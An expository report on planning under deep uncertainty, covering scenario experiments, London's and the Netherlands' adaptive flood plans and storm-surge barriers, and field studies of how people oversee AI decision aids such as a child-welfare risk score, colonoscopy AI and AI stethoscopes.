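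*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017; Columbia Climate School) reports a controlled experiment that compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery that met several objectives under great uncertainty. They all used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many strategies, but one version gave best-estimate probabilities and the other gave alternative scenarios. Participants who saw scenarios were significantly more likely than those who saw forecasts to choose strategies that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty.

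According to Columbia Climate School's *Subaward*, the researchers hypothesized that scenarios help people restructure a decision by designing additional and adaptive options. But the two groups explored the options in similar ways and differed in what they chose. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the scenario group's closer attention to the worst futures.

Focusing on the worst case does not always favour an adaptive plan. In the three-dike example, the council chose the high dike over the one it can raise later because it focused on the worst case. The experiment also counts a robust choice as a success. Someone who trusts the forecast might dispute this, because if the forecast is good, a robust strategy may give worse results in exchange for protection that nobody needs.

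In an experiment on product demand, people who received best-case and worst-case scenarios along with past sales figures made less accurate forecasts, and then worse production decisions, than people who received only the sales figures. Those given scenarios seemed to focus on whichever one matched the latest sales figure and discount the other. Past sales are a reasonable guide to next month's, so people in that task needed a forecast rather than scenarios. The two results are compatible if scenarios help mainly where forecasts are poor, but neither experiment tested this by varying the quality of the forecast.

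### Building a model with a language model

Participants in these experiments received a finished simulation, but a council has to get one built. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT 5.2 Instant could produce a first version from a description in ordinary language. ChatGPT first identified the model's parts, such as the decisions, objectives and uncertainties. It then described the problem from two points of view, combined the two descriptions into one model, and wrote the model as a computer program.

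One test problem was about a town whose farms and factories pollute a lake. If X is the amount of pollution this year, next year's amount is

X + emissions + X^q / (1 + X^q) − bX + natural inflow

The third term is the pollution that the lake recycles, and bX is the amount it clears naturally. With the paper's settings of q = 2 and b = 0.42, the two are equal when X is about 0.54. If all inflows stopped, the lake would slowly recover from X = 0.5 but keep getting dirtier from X = 0.6. In the other problem, a wind-power company bids in an electricity market. The researchers described this problem fully in some runs and only briefly in others.

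The researchers used a checklist to compare each answer with their own full description, and they tested the finished program. They asked for corrections until everything matched. The table shows the average number of correction rounds over four runs.

| Step | Lake | Market, full description | Market, brief description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the parts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Describe two points of view | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
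| Combine them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the program | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Some of the errors would have mattered in a real plan. In one run, ChatGPT treated the lake's danger point as a fixed number, although it depends on b and q, whose values nobody knows. If b were 0.3 instead of 0.42, the danger point would fall from 0.54 to 0.33, but a model with the danger point fixed at 0.54 would still show a lake at 0.5 as safe. The program in that run also searched for the danger point in the wrong range and generated the natural inflow incorrectly. In the market problem, programs mishandled bids priced exactly at the market price. Pei and colleagues warn that such code can run without crashing and still give wrong results.

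The researchers could find these errors because they already knew what the right model looked like. When they started from the brief description, they supplied the missing details themselves over several rounds. A council does not have a full description to compare the model with, so it could easily miss an omission such as the link between the substation and the pumps.

The scoring also penalised unrequested suggestions, which planners might want. In the run with the brief description, ChatGPT suggested that some of the quantities treated as constant might shift over the long term, and the researchers had it remove this because their description did not include it. They also chose the Instant version of ChatGPT partly because the Thinking version kept adding components that nobody had specified. Some of those additions may have been clutter, but planners under deep uncertainty need to hear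 about possibilities they have left out. The researchers also named the two points of view in advance, so the study provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT can find a group that planners have overlooked. No stakeholders took part, and the researchers did not measure whether the resulting models improved anyone's decisions.

### Exploring a simulated crowd

In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) observed people using a tool that simulates 12,278 people at a university's outdoor graduation ceremony. A language model decides where each simulated person wants to go and gives a reason, and a conventional program handles movement, crowding and hazards. Planners can move police or exits, reword an announcement, question a simulated person, or return to an earlier moment and try something else.

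Five emergency planners from one university team tested it. Each spent 30 minutes on a guided tornado exercise and 45 minutes planning the response to a gunman. Three of them then compared their results and worked on the gunman case together for 40 minutes. In the individual gunman sessions, the planners created 14 simulations and made 259 changes to them. Three of the five branched off from an earlier run, typically after looking into why their first attempt had gone wrong.

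The most useful discovery, about wheelchair ramps, came when one planner saw simulated people with accessibility needs cross the entire stadium during the shooting because only one exit was accessible to them. The team had not raised this problem in its earlier discussion exercises. The finding is convincing because anyone can confirm it on a map of the exits, so it hardly depends on how realistic the simulated people are.

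Other results depend on behaviour that the tool got wrong. During the shooting, simulated people gathered in orderly groups, and a planner who questioned them learned that they were reaching a consensus before moving. She knew that real people would not do this. Another planner noticed that the simulated people's answers were too similar. Both planners had enough experience to object, but a novice might not. Another participant said the tool had so many features that she sometimes forgot she could inspect the simulated people's reasons.

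The joint session produced the fewest simulated deaths and the most efficient evacuation. This result does not show that working together improved the plan, because the three planners had already practised on the same case alone, and the simulated crowd did not panic as a real one might. The planners' usability scores for the tool averaged 70.7 out of 100 and ranged from 46.7 to 86.7. Li and colleagues present the study as exploratory, and it had no comparison group, such as a team using only a map and discussion. They recorded what the planners did, noticed and thought of the tool, but did not measure the quality of the planners' decisions.

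### Scoring decisions without an answer key

In the mammogram experiments, researchers could count mistakes because they knew the correct score for each image. An experiment on sea walls will end before anyone knows the best height, so researchers have to measure something other than mistakes.

One substitute is agreement with other people. Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, had GPT-4 score local climate policies on criteria such as health and access to services. The resulting ranking roughly agreed with one based on scores from members of the research team, mostly students, whom the paper describes as well informed but not expert. Bina and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's scores can serve as a starting point for discussion. Agreement cannot support a stronger claim, because the team members and GPT-4 may have learned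 the same mistaken ideas from the same sources.

Researchers can also evaluate the decision process, for example by observing whether a council considered several futures or asked what the model left out. Andrew Parker, who worked on the fishery experiment, compares scenarios and forecasts by asking what an effective decision process needs, according to Maven's Notebook's *Considering the role of individual cognition when using scenarios* (2023). In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) used behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers to evaluate scenario discovery. But a careful process can still end in a bad choice, and researchers would have to measure how much it improves the odds of a good one.

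In a microworld, experimenters can score the outcomes of decisions, but only in a simulation whose rules they wrote. Writing the rules is also the main advantage for testing AI advice, because experimenters can give the AI a model that leaves one of them out. One group of officials could manage a coastal town for fifty simulated years with the AI's advice, and another group could manage it without. The experimenters would know which rule the AI's model lacked and could count how many officials noticed it before the streets flooded.

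## Adaptive plans and flood barriers in operation

Officials running a real adaptive plan, unlike the designers of a microworld, don't know what their model leaves out, and they may wait decades to learn whether their decisions were right. London and the Netherlands have run such plans for more than ten years, long enough to show how people interpret signposts and respond to them. Both also rely on storm-surge barriers, and a person or a computer must decide within hours whether to close them.

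### London's plan for the Thames

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan with its partners in 2012. The plan covers 1.42 million people and 330 kilometres of walls and embankments. Upstream of the Thames Barrier in east London, the walls hold back ordinary high tides and the barrier keeps out storm tides, while the walls downstream must keep out both.

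The plan's largest decision is what should follow the present barrier. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets out seven options:

- Improve the existing barrier.
- Store flood water on four areas of marsh, and improve the barrier later.
- Build a new barrier with one set of gates at Long Reach, further downstream.
- Build the same kind of barrier at Gravesend Reach, further downstream still.
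- Build a barrier with two sets of gates and locks for ships, at Long Reach, at Gravesend Reach or by converting the existing one (three options).

The Agency cannot justify the cost of two sets of gates on current projections, but it expects London to need them by 2120 whatever it builds first. The other four options have very similar balances of costs and benefits. The Agency will choose by 2040, and the chosen option has to be working by 2070. Until it chooses, it needs rights to land for all the options, in an area where demand for land is very high. The imaginary town has the same expense on a smaller scale when it keeps a strip beside its low dike free of houses.

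Every five years the Environment Agency checks ten indicators, which its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) divides into 27 more detailed ones. Five cover sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, and how the barrier operates. The other five cover people and property, erosion, habitat, the social and commercial value of the estuary, and attitudes to flood risk. After ten years, the Agency reviews the whole plan and can move deadlines, revise its recommendations or switch to another pathway. As with tipping points in DAPP, if the sea rises faster, a deadline comes sooner, but the required height of a wall does not change.

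The monitoring review of 2021 found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by about 15 centimetres between 1911 and 2018. The rise averaged 1.4 millimetres a year over the whole period but 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. River flows also seemed to be increasing, but they vary so much naturally that the Agency could not tell whether the increase would last. It had no new figures on public views of flood risk because the pandemic had forced it to cancel the survey.

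### Why the deadlines moved

The Agency had planned to update the plan in 2022 and did so in April 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the main changes:

| Decision or work | Plan of 2012 | Update of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Time for planning the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
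| Choose what follows the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have it working | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Favoured options | Two | None, all stay open |

The upstream deadline depends on how often the barrier closes. Staff cannot maintain the gates while they are in use, so the Agency wants to keep closures to an average of at most 50 a year. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close more often to stop high tides from overtopping the walls upstream. Higher walls would let the Agency leave the gates open on more of these tides.

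The Agency used to estimate when closures would reach the limit from the average height of spring tides, the largest in the monthly cycle. It now has a tool that simulates many possible futures and counts the closures in each. In *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, Brand and Haigh explain that the tool also covers storm surges, river flow, better forecasting and tidal cycles that last several years. They attribute the change in the estimated date from 2065 to 2050 partly to new climate data and partly to the peaks of those cycles. Some of the 15-year difference therefore comes from a better calculation rather than faster sea-level rise. Brand works for the Agency and Haigh helped to build the tool, so their account of its usefulness is not independent.

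People had set the limit of 50 closures and decided to plan for the highest sea-level scenario in the official 2018 projections, so the change was not an automatic response to a gauge reading. A lower scenario would probably have given a later date. The deadline for choosing the next barrier moved for a different reason. The Agency had revised its estimate of how long planning and approval take, and it needed to leave enough time for both before construction. Planners have to make such revisions whenever a trigger must allow for lead time.

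The review changed dates and kept options open but left the pathway unchanged. When the Environment Agency announced the update, it said that London would "remain on the right pathway". This was a weak test of whether the Agency would ever switch, because the next real choice between pathways is not due until 2040. It is also unclear whether the adaptive plan led to the earlier deadlines, since officials with a conventional plan might also have brought theirs forward when new projections appeared. However, the Agency did keep monitoring for a decade and act on what it found, which is the part of an adaptive plan that the three-dike example showed to be fragile.

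### When operators can move a signpost

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Senior Agency officials had told ministers that the gates were closing more often than expected, according to Greenwich Wire (2026), which relayed the report. The IET, a British engineering institution, gave the reported cost as at least £20 billion.

If that is right, the plan has a serious timing problem, because it allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation. A replacement needed by 2060 would have to be chosen by 2030, and one needed by 2050 would have had to be chosen by 2020. The 30 years may include some slack, but a choice in 2040 would leave only 10 to 20 years. The Agency also intends to have the land ready for 2050, which would be too late for a barrier that has to be working by then. The reports of an earlier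 deadline are second-hand accounts of advice to ministers, and the published deadline is still 2070.

The Environment Agency expects the barrier to stop giving enough protection against storm tides in 2070, but frequent use could make it unreliable before then. How often it closes depends partly on the sea and partly on its operators. The Agency's *West London Communities Information Page* describes how they extended its use to river floods, which it was not originally designed for. Closing the gates at low tide keeps the sea out and leaves room upstream for water coming down the river.

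According to e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the barrier closed only four times in the 1980s. Closures rose to 35 in the next decade and 75 in the one after, then levelled off at 74 in the 2010s. Fifty of the 74 closures in the 2010s came in the wet winter of 2013–14, most of them because of river floods. Someone using the number of closures as their only signpost might have concluded in 2014 that the barrier had reached its limit, and in 2019 that it could serve for many more years. Averaging closures over several years smooths out such jumps but also delays the warning.

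Haigh told the same publication that if closures for river floods continued, the barrier would reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035. He was fairly confident that it could last until 2050 or 2060 if the Agency stopped those closures, improved its forecasts and eventually raised London's walls. The Agency plans to stop using the barrier for smaller river floods. This would protect the barrier but increase the flood risk in parts of west London, where the Agency says it will work with communities on other measures. A model can estimate how many closures the change would avoid, but people have to decide whether that justifies the extra risk to those households. Dam operators have had to defend comparable choices in court.

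Better forecasts reduce closures because controllers can leave a smaller margin for error. Suppose the walls can hold a tide of 5 metres and a forecast can be 30 centimetres too low. Controllers must then close the barrier whenever the forecast is above 4.7 metres. If 40 tides a year have forecasts above 4.7 metres and only ten of those are above 5, three-quarters of the closures are made only to allow for forecasting error. If the possible error fell to 15 centimetres and 20 forecasts a year exceeded 4.85 metres, closures would halve. Brand and Haigh say the Agency can use the tool to test what happens if forecasts do not improve as expected, in which case it may have to move the deadlines again.

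### Who reads the signals in the Netherlands

The Dutch Delta Programme prepares the country for floods and water shortages. Its plan combines near-term work, such as strengthening dikes and adding sand to beaches, with later options, such as raising the level of Lake IJsselmeer. In London's review cycle, one agency and its partners are responsible for monitoring and revision, whereas the Dutch have set up a separate Signal Group of ten experts from research institutes on climate, water and the economy.

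The group monitors outside developments and reports any that may require the programme to carry out or adjust part of the plan. It cannot order a new dike itself; the Delta Commissioner, who leads the programme, proposes changes to the government, and ministers and parliament decide on national policy and funding.

Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, describe how the programme chose what to watch. It first listed the plan's key decisions, tipping points and assumptions, and then the developments that could bring on a decision or make an assumption false. It chose signposts for those developments, tested whether they would give timely and reliable signals, and considered whether decision-makers would find them convincing. For each signpost, it also recorded who should collect the information. Some examples are:

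| Development | Main signpost | Additional signpost | Who collects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise | Projected rise on the Dutch coast by 2050, 2100 and 2200 | Measured global average sea level | Signal Group |
| Higher sea and storm surges | How often three storm-surge barriers close | Alarms for a possible closure | Regional programmes |
| Changing rivers | Projected extreme flows in the Rhine and Meuse | Average summer flow, and flows in ten European rivers | Signal Group with other programmes |
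| Salt in fresh water | How often and how long water intakes stop | Highest salt level at intakes | Freshwater programme |
| Heavy rain | Frequency and intensity of extreme rainfall | Damage assessments | Signal Group and the weather institute |

The group does not treat one unusual measurement as proof of change. It can compare several rivers, look at both causes and effects, and ask water managers what a signal might mean. A weak signal may justify studying the next action, while a strong one indicates that a tipping point is likely. Because the managers who would have to act on a signal help interpret it, they are more likely to accept it, but they could also play down an inconvenient one.

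By 2018, the group had given early warnings about faster sea-level rise and heavier rain. The sea-level warning led to further research but had not changed the plan or sped up its implementation. As in London, nobody had switched pathway. The evidence for the framework is also limited because the programme was not due to start using the full monitoring system until the following year, and one of the three authors worked for the Delta Commissioner. They report that some stakeholders doubted the system was worth having, since the programme already used scenarios and reviewed its plans every six years.

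*Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2017) had already examined who should monitor what for the programme. It distinguishes technical signposts from political ones and concludes that they need different people and different ways of learning. Engineers can measure the salt at a water intake, for instance, but cannot decide how much salt farmers should accept.

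People may also respond to a threshold by avoiding it. Hermans and colleagues describe a water company that required central approval for replacements that cost more than a set amount. Its engineers stayed below that amount by ordering parts separately, which made the water supply more reliable but raised costs. A council that must spend heavily once a signpost reaches its trigger has a similar reason to redefine the signpost. But a council that never changes its signposts may miss something nobody foresaw. Hermans and colleagues warn about both dangers and add that frequent changes make the people who supply the data tired and cynical.

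### Early signals and reliable signals

A useful signal must come early enough for people to act, without too many false or missed alarms. Haasnoot and colleagues separate signposts that measure outside conditions, such as global sea level, from those that measure how well the system performs, such as flood damage. Outside conditions often give an earlier and clearer signal because fewer other factors affect them. Performance signposts may be more convincing to officials because they measure something officials are responsible for.

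A simplified calculation shows how much time is at stake. Suppose analysts want to detect an extra sea-level rise of 2 millimetres a year. Ordinary variation moves each year's local average up or down by about 30 millimetres, and the years are independent. If they fit a straight line through n years of data, the standard error of its slope is roughly

30 × √(12 / n³) millimetres a year

With a threshold of two standard errors for the extra slope, it takes about 22 years of data to have an even chance of detecting a change. When no extra rise exists, a single test gives a false alarm about 2% of the time. Raising the threshold to three standard errors cuts the false alarm rate to about one in 700 but lengthens the wait to 29 years. If the global average varies by only 5 millimetres from year to year, the test with the two-standard-error threshold takes about seven years.

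The seven years are attractive, but global sea level is an indirect guide to sea level at one coast, where winds, currents and sinking land can make the sea rise faster or slower. The calculation also leaves out the cycles in real sea levels, and analysts who repeat the test every year will get a false-alarm rate above 2%. It therefore makes sense to watch both levels, using the global figure to start designs and research and the local one to support expensive construction.

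A similar choice arises with the storm-surge barriers. Some barriers rarely close, so the programme also counts the alarms that warn of a possible closure. Alarms occur more often and are likely to reveal a trend earlier, although some are not followed by a closure.

### A barrier that closes itself

The Maeslant barrier, finished in 1997, protects Rotterdam with two floating gates, each 210 metres long, in the shipping channel to the sea. Its designers wanted to exclude human error from the decision to close the gates. Jan Tretmans, Klaas Wijbrans and Michel Chaudron described the resulting software in 2001. It determines when to close and open the barrier, and can do both without human help.

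Under the usual rule, the barrier closes if the forecast water level reaches 3 metres above the Dutch reference level at Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, further inland. The port warns ships about four hours before the closing procedure begins and stops traffic two hours later. Water then fills the docks where the gates rest, and the gates float out into the channel and sink to the bottom.

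Tretmans and his colleagues used formal methods, writing parts of the design in mathematical notation and using tools to check it for errors. These methods can show that a design meets its specification, but not that 3 metres is the right threshold or that a forecast is correct, so people remain responsible for both.

Managers lowered the threshold for the 2007 storm season to test the barrier in real conditions, and its gates closed in a storm for the first time that November. They closed in another storm in January 2018. In December 2023, during Storm Pia, the computer closed them at the usual threshold for the first time. Staff test the barrier every year, supervise its closures, and can operate it by hand if the system fails.

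Human controllers decide when to close the Thames Barrier. They close it when forecasts show that a very high tide or a storm tide would overtop the walls upstream. They normally begin soon after low tide, about four hours before the peak reaches the barrier, and closing all the gates takes about an hour and a half. They can also anticipate a run of high tides. In February 2026, for example, the Environment Agency's *Agencies warn of unsettled weather expected until at least mid-March* (2026) announced a closure because of high tides expected over the following days.

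| | Thames Barrier | Maeslant barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Human controllers | Computer |
| Rule | Close if the forecast would overtop upstream walls | Close if the forecast reaches a fixed level |
| Time needed | Closing starts about four hours before the peak | Ships get about four hours' notice before closing starts |
| Case for reliability | Regular use, testing and enough time for maintenance | Checked software, yearly tests and staff on hand |
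| Storm or flood closures | 188 by the end of 2019 | Three by the end of 2023 |
| Human power to intervene | Controllers make the decision | Staff can take over if the system fails |

The different arrangements may suit how often each barrier closes. When the Thames Barrier was built, engineers expected it to close two or three times a year, but it has averaged six or seven closures a year since the mid-2000s, according to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*. Its controllers therefore get regular practice. Designers expected the Maeslant barrier to close about once in ten years, so a controller there might make the decision only three or four times in a career.

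This supports letting the computer decide, but Bainbridge's problem remains. If the computer fails during a storm, the staff must take over a task they have hardly ever performed under those conditions. They must also judge quickly whether the computer has failed or is correctly waiting. Yearly tests maintain their skill at moving the gates but give them less practice in making that judgement.

### What a record of closures can prove

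The designers of the Maeslant barrier aimed for no more than one failure in 1,000 attempts to close. The Dutch authorities later used a figure of about one in 100. If a dangerous surge comes once in ten years, a failure rate of one in 100 means one failure in 1,000 years on average. If rising seas made such surges yearly, the barrier would fail once in 100 years on average, even with equally reliable gates and software.

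Three successful storm closures provide very little evidence about which rate is correct. The probability of three successes in a row is more than 99% if the barrier fails once in 1,000 attempts, 97% if it fails once in 100, and still 73% if it fails once in ten. Engineers would need about 300 closures without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100, which would take about 3,000 years at one storm closure every ten years.

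The Thames Barrier can build up a record faster, but even 200 closures without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 1.5%, at the same confidence level. This calculation also assumes constant conditions, but the gates are aging and the sea is rising. Engineers therefore have to estimate a barrier's reliability largely from its parts, such as pumps, power supplies and software, and from the people who repair them. Such estimates can miss a fault that disables several parts at once.

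Comparing the two barriers' records would not show whether people or computers make better decisions, because there are only two barriers and they have different gates, rivers, ships and thresholds. A better test would give controllers and software the same forecasts, then count the missed surges and needless closures. Engineers could do this with recorded storms without moving a gate, although controllers might decide differently if they knew that a mistake would not flood a city.

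## AI decision support observed at work

People may decide differently when a mistake could hurt someone, but experimenters can't ethically plant wrong advice in real cases, so they have to wait for a system to produce errors on its own. This happened at a child-welfare hotline in the United States, where trained staff worked for months with a tool that sometimes displayed the wrong score.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

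*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to have the family investigated. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condensed hundreds of pieces of government data about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for risk of removal from the home was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

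A technical fault sometimes made the tool read parts of a family's history as zero when they were not. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but a few were far off. The researchers later compared the scores workers had seen with the scores they should have seen. They analysed 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate. The events are now about nine years old, and the tool gave only a number, so the study is weak evidence of how staff would treat a language model that gives reasons for its answer.

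The workers did use the tool. They still investigated about 45% of calls, but chose different ones. They investigated 71% of families whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, up from 58%. But they also overrode the tool by not investigating 34% of all the calls it labelled mandatory, and 43% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

Workers did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher and 15% of the others. Families who should have had the mandatory label were investigated about equally often whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. Workers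 showed no clear ability to correct scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a similar accident in Maryland, where the sentences recommended to judges contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. In both places, people corrected errors in one direction more readily than in the other, which a single detection rate would not show. The duty officer at the barrier might likewise catch most of the surges the system misses but hardly any of the needless closures it recommends.

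The researchers talked to county staff about why the workers had done so well. The workers heard the call themselves and had the time and access to look up the correct history in the county's records. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They also had the authority to disagree with it, although sometimes only with a supervisor's approval. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers could not test them because they were studying past decisions and could not vary the conditions.

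The results do not prove that workers noticed the errors. A worker who gave the call and the score equal weight, and never suspected the score, would still investigate more of the families whose scores were too low, because calls about families with a serious history often sound worrying too. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the data behind each score. But workers might also have trusted that display and stopped opening the original records. For the council, the lesson would be to keep the pier gauge visible to the duty officer at all times, since it can improve her decisions even when she trusts the software.

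A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the tool should have displayed. A correctly calculated score could still be wrong about a family, and the county learned much less about families it did not visit. Workers who departed from a correct score were not necessarily making a mistake either, because the score covers only some of the reasons for investigating. Workers overrode 34% of mandatory labels, but for these reasons that figure cannot be used directly to calculate how many overrides were helpful or harmful.

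The study also found that, among families who should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about as often in poor neighbourhoods as in richer ones. This is some evidence against the concern that staff follow advice selectively.

### Endoscopists working without their AI

The hotline workers had learned their job without the tool, and Bainbridge predicted that such skills would fade once a machine took over. Colonoscopy has provided a test of this prediction. Doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can now mark suspicious spots on the live picture.

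Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of 28 years. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

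*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review of the study for other specialists, gives several reasons for caution. The two groups of patients differed, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded. It is unclear whether chance alone decided which patients had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period. The study also does not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Sánchez adds that the season or an existing trend might explain the drop. However, one recorded difference should have raised the rate slightly, because the second period included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas.

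The average number of adenomas found per patient also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but chance could explain that. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, and eight cancers compared with six before. If the decline is real, it may be mainly in small growths, but the study was too small to settle this.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a trial in Norway, found no decline. It followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that usually rises and falls with adenoma detection.

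| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They seem to have kept part of the gain after losing access, but that remaining gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors did not benefit from the AI, and they did not do measurably worse after losing it.

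The Norwegian results do not refute the Polish study. They are compatible with the experienced doctors' rate having fallen to as low as about 23% or risen to as high as about 31%, so they do not rule out a loss of five points. Individual doctors also varied widely. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

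It may also matter that doctors in the Norwegian study stopped using the AI altogether, whereas those in the Polish study alternated between days with it and days without. A doctor who alternates may still half expect the AI to point things out. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill, and three months does seem a short time in which to lose a skill built up over 28 years. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre had the same worry, that doctors might put less effort into their own decisions once AI was in use. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes over less of the picture when AI was marking it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by following doctors for longer after they stop using AI, because attention should recover much faster than skill.

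Trainees may respond differently again. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors whose initial training included AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors and used existing records.

Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that trials overstate the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had already used it and become worse at working without it. A review of 44 randomised trials found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of eight percentage points. If prior AI use had lowered the comparison doctors' detection rate by six points, only two of the eight would be an improvement on performance before AI. Zhou considers this possibility hard to support without checking each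 trial's design. A council could avoid the problem by measuring its duty officers' unaided performance before it installs any software.

### Stethoscopes that doctors stopped using

People can rely too much on a system only if they use it, and many don't. The TRICORDER trial in Britain, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, tested a stethoscope that records heart sounds and electrical signals and uses AI to look for heart failure, irregular rhythms and valve disease. The trial randomly assigned 96 general practices to receive the device and 109 to carry on as usual.

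Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that, after 12 months, practices with the device had not detected significantly more cases of any of the three conditions than practices without it. Practices with the device recorded 1,342 new cases of heart failure among about 702,000 registered patients (1.9 per 1,000), and those without it recorded 1,984 among about 851,000 (2.3 per 1,000). The raw rate was therefore lower with the device, although the two groups of practices may have differed to begin with.

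The main reason was that few doctors used it. The British Heart Foundation, a charity that helped pay for the trial, reports in *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it only infrequently. Doctors examined 12,725 patients with it, or 1.8% of those registered. Even if these patients were already five times as likely as average to be diagnosed with heart failure, and the device doubled that chance, the practices would find only about 9% more cases in total. An increase that small is easy to miss among ordinary differences between practices.

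Patients whose doctors did use the device were nearly twice as likely as similar patients to be diagnosed with heart failure, and three times as likely to be diagnosed with an irregular heart rhythm. These comparisons probably overstate the device's effect. The trial plan, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, let doctors choose when to use it. A doctor may have used it because something about the patient worried her, and matching patients by their records cannot fully account for a worry she didn't write down.

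The trial's researchers blame practical problems with the device. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, one of them explains that it added steps to a consultation and did not fit well with the practices' electronic records. Doctors could also have had good reason to doubt the device, because two-thirds of the patients it flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it, although a blood test or scan can correct a false alarm.

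This differs from algorithm aversion, because many of these doctors never asked for the advice. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the score appeared on the screen automatically for 92.5% of calls. If the council checked only the accuracy of its forecasting software, it could make the same mistake as the practices and not notice if the night shift had stopped logging in.

Hinze also describes a smaller study in which study staff, not doctors, used an AI stethoscope on 357 patients. It detected 92% of significant valve disease, compared with 46% for an ordinary stethoscope. Only 13 patients had the disease in an audible form, so the figures are very uncertain. Because the staff made sure the device was used, the study also could not have shown whether doctors would use it themselves, which was the problem that decided the outcome of TRICORDER.

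### What overseers say about the work

Records show what people did with a system, but seldom why. Researchers at Saarland University in Germany and their partners have asked people who oversee AI what the work is like. Their studies are small, and the first took place in workshops, not on the job.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gathered 12 people with experience of grading in computer science or psychology. In groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check how an AI had marked 82 test answers, which left under 15 seconds for each answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the results, but soon found this inefficient and frustrating. Some then turned to answers the AI had given zero or full marks, where they expected it to do worst, and others to students on the edge of failing. A few picked whatever was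 easiest or most fun to check.

The participants had never overseen an AI grader before, and complacency usually follows a run of good results, so their apparent vigilance may not last. Their first reaction still suggests that people who have spent years doing a task tend to keep doing it when asked to oversee it. Two groups designed a screen with no button for accepting an individual mark, so that overseers would not feel obliged to rule on every answer. Another participant wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about, because she would be needed most there.

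Overseers' feelings about an error can also affect whether they look for it. One participant searched for answers the AI had marked too generously, because this seemed the most efficient method, but felt bad about taking marks away. Another in the same group looked for students whom the AI had marked too harshly, and enjoyed the work more. If graders generally follow such feelings, they will check harsh marks more than generous ones, much as the hotline workers corrected low scores more often than high ones.

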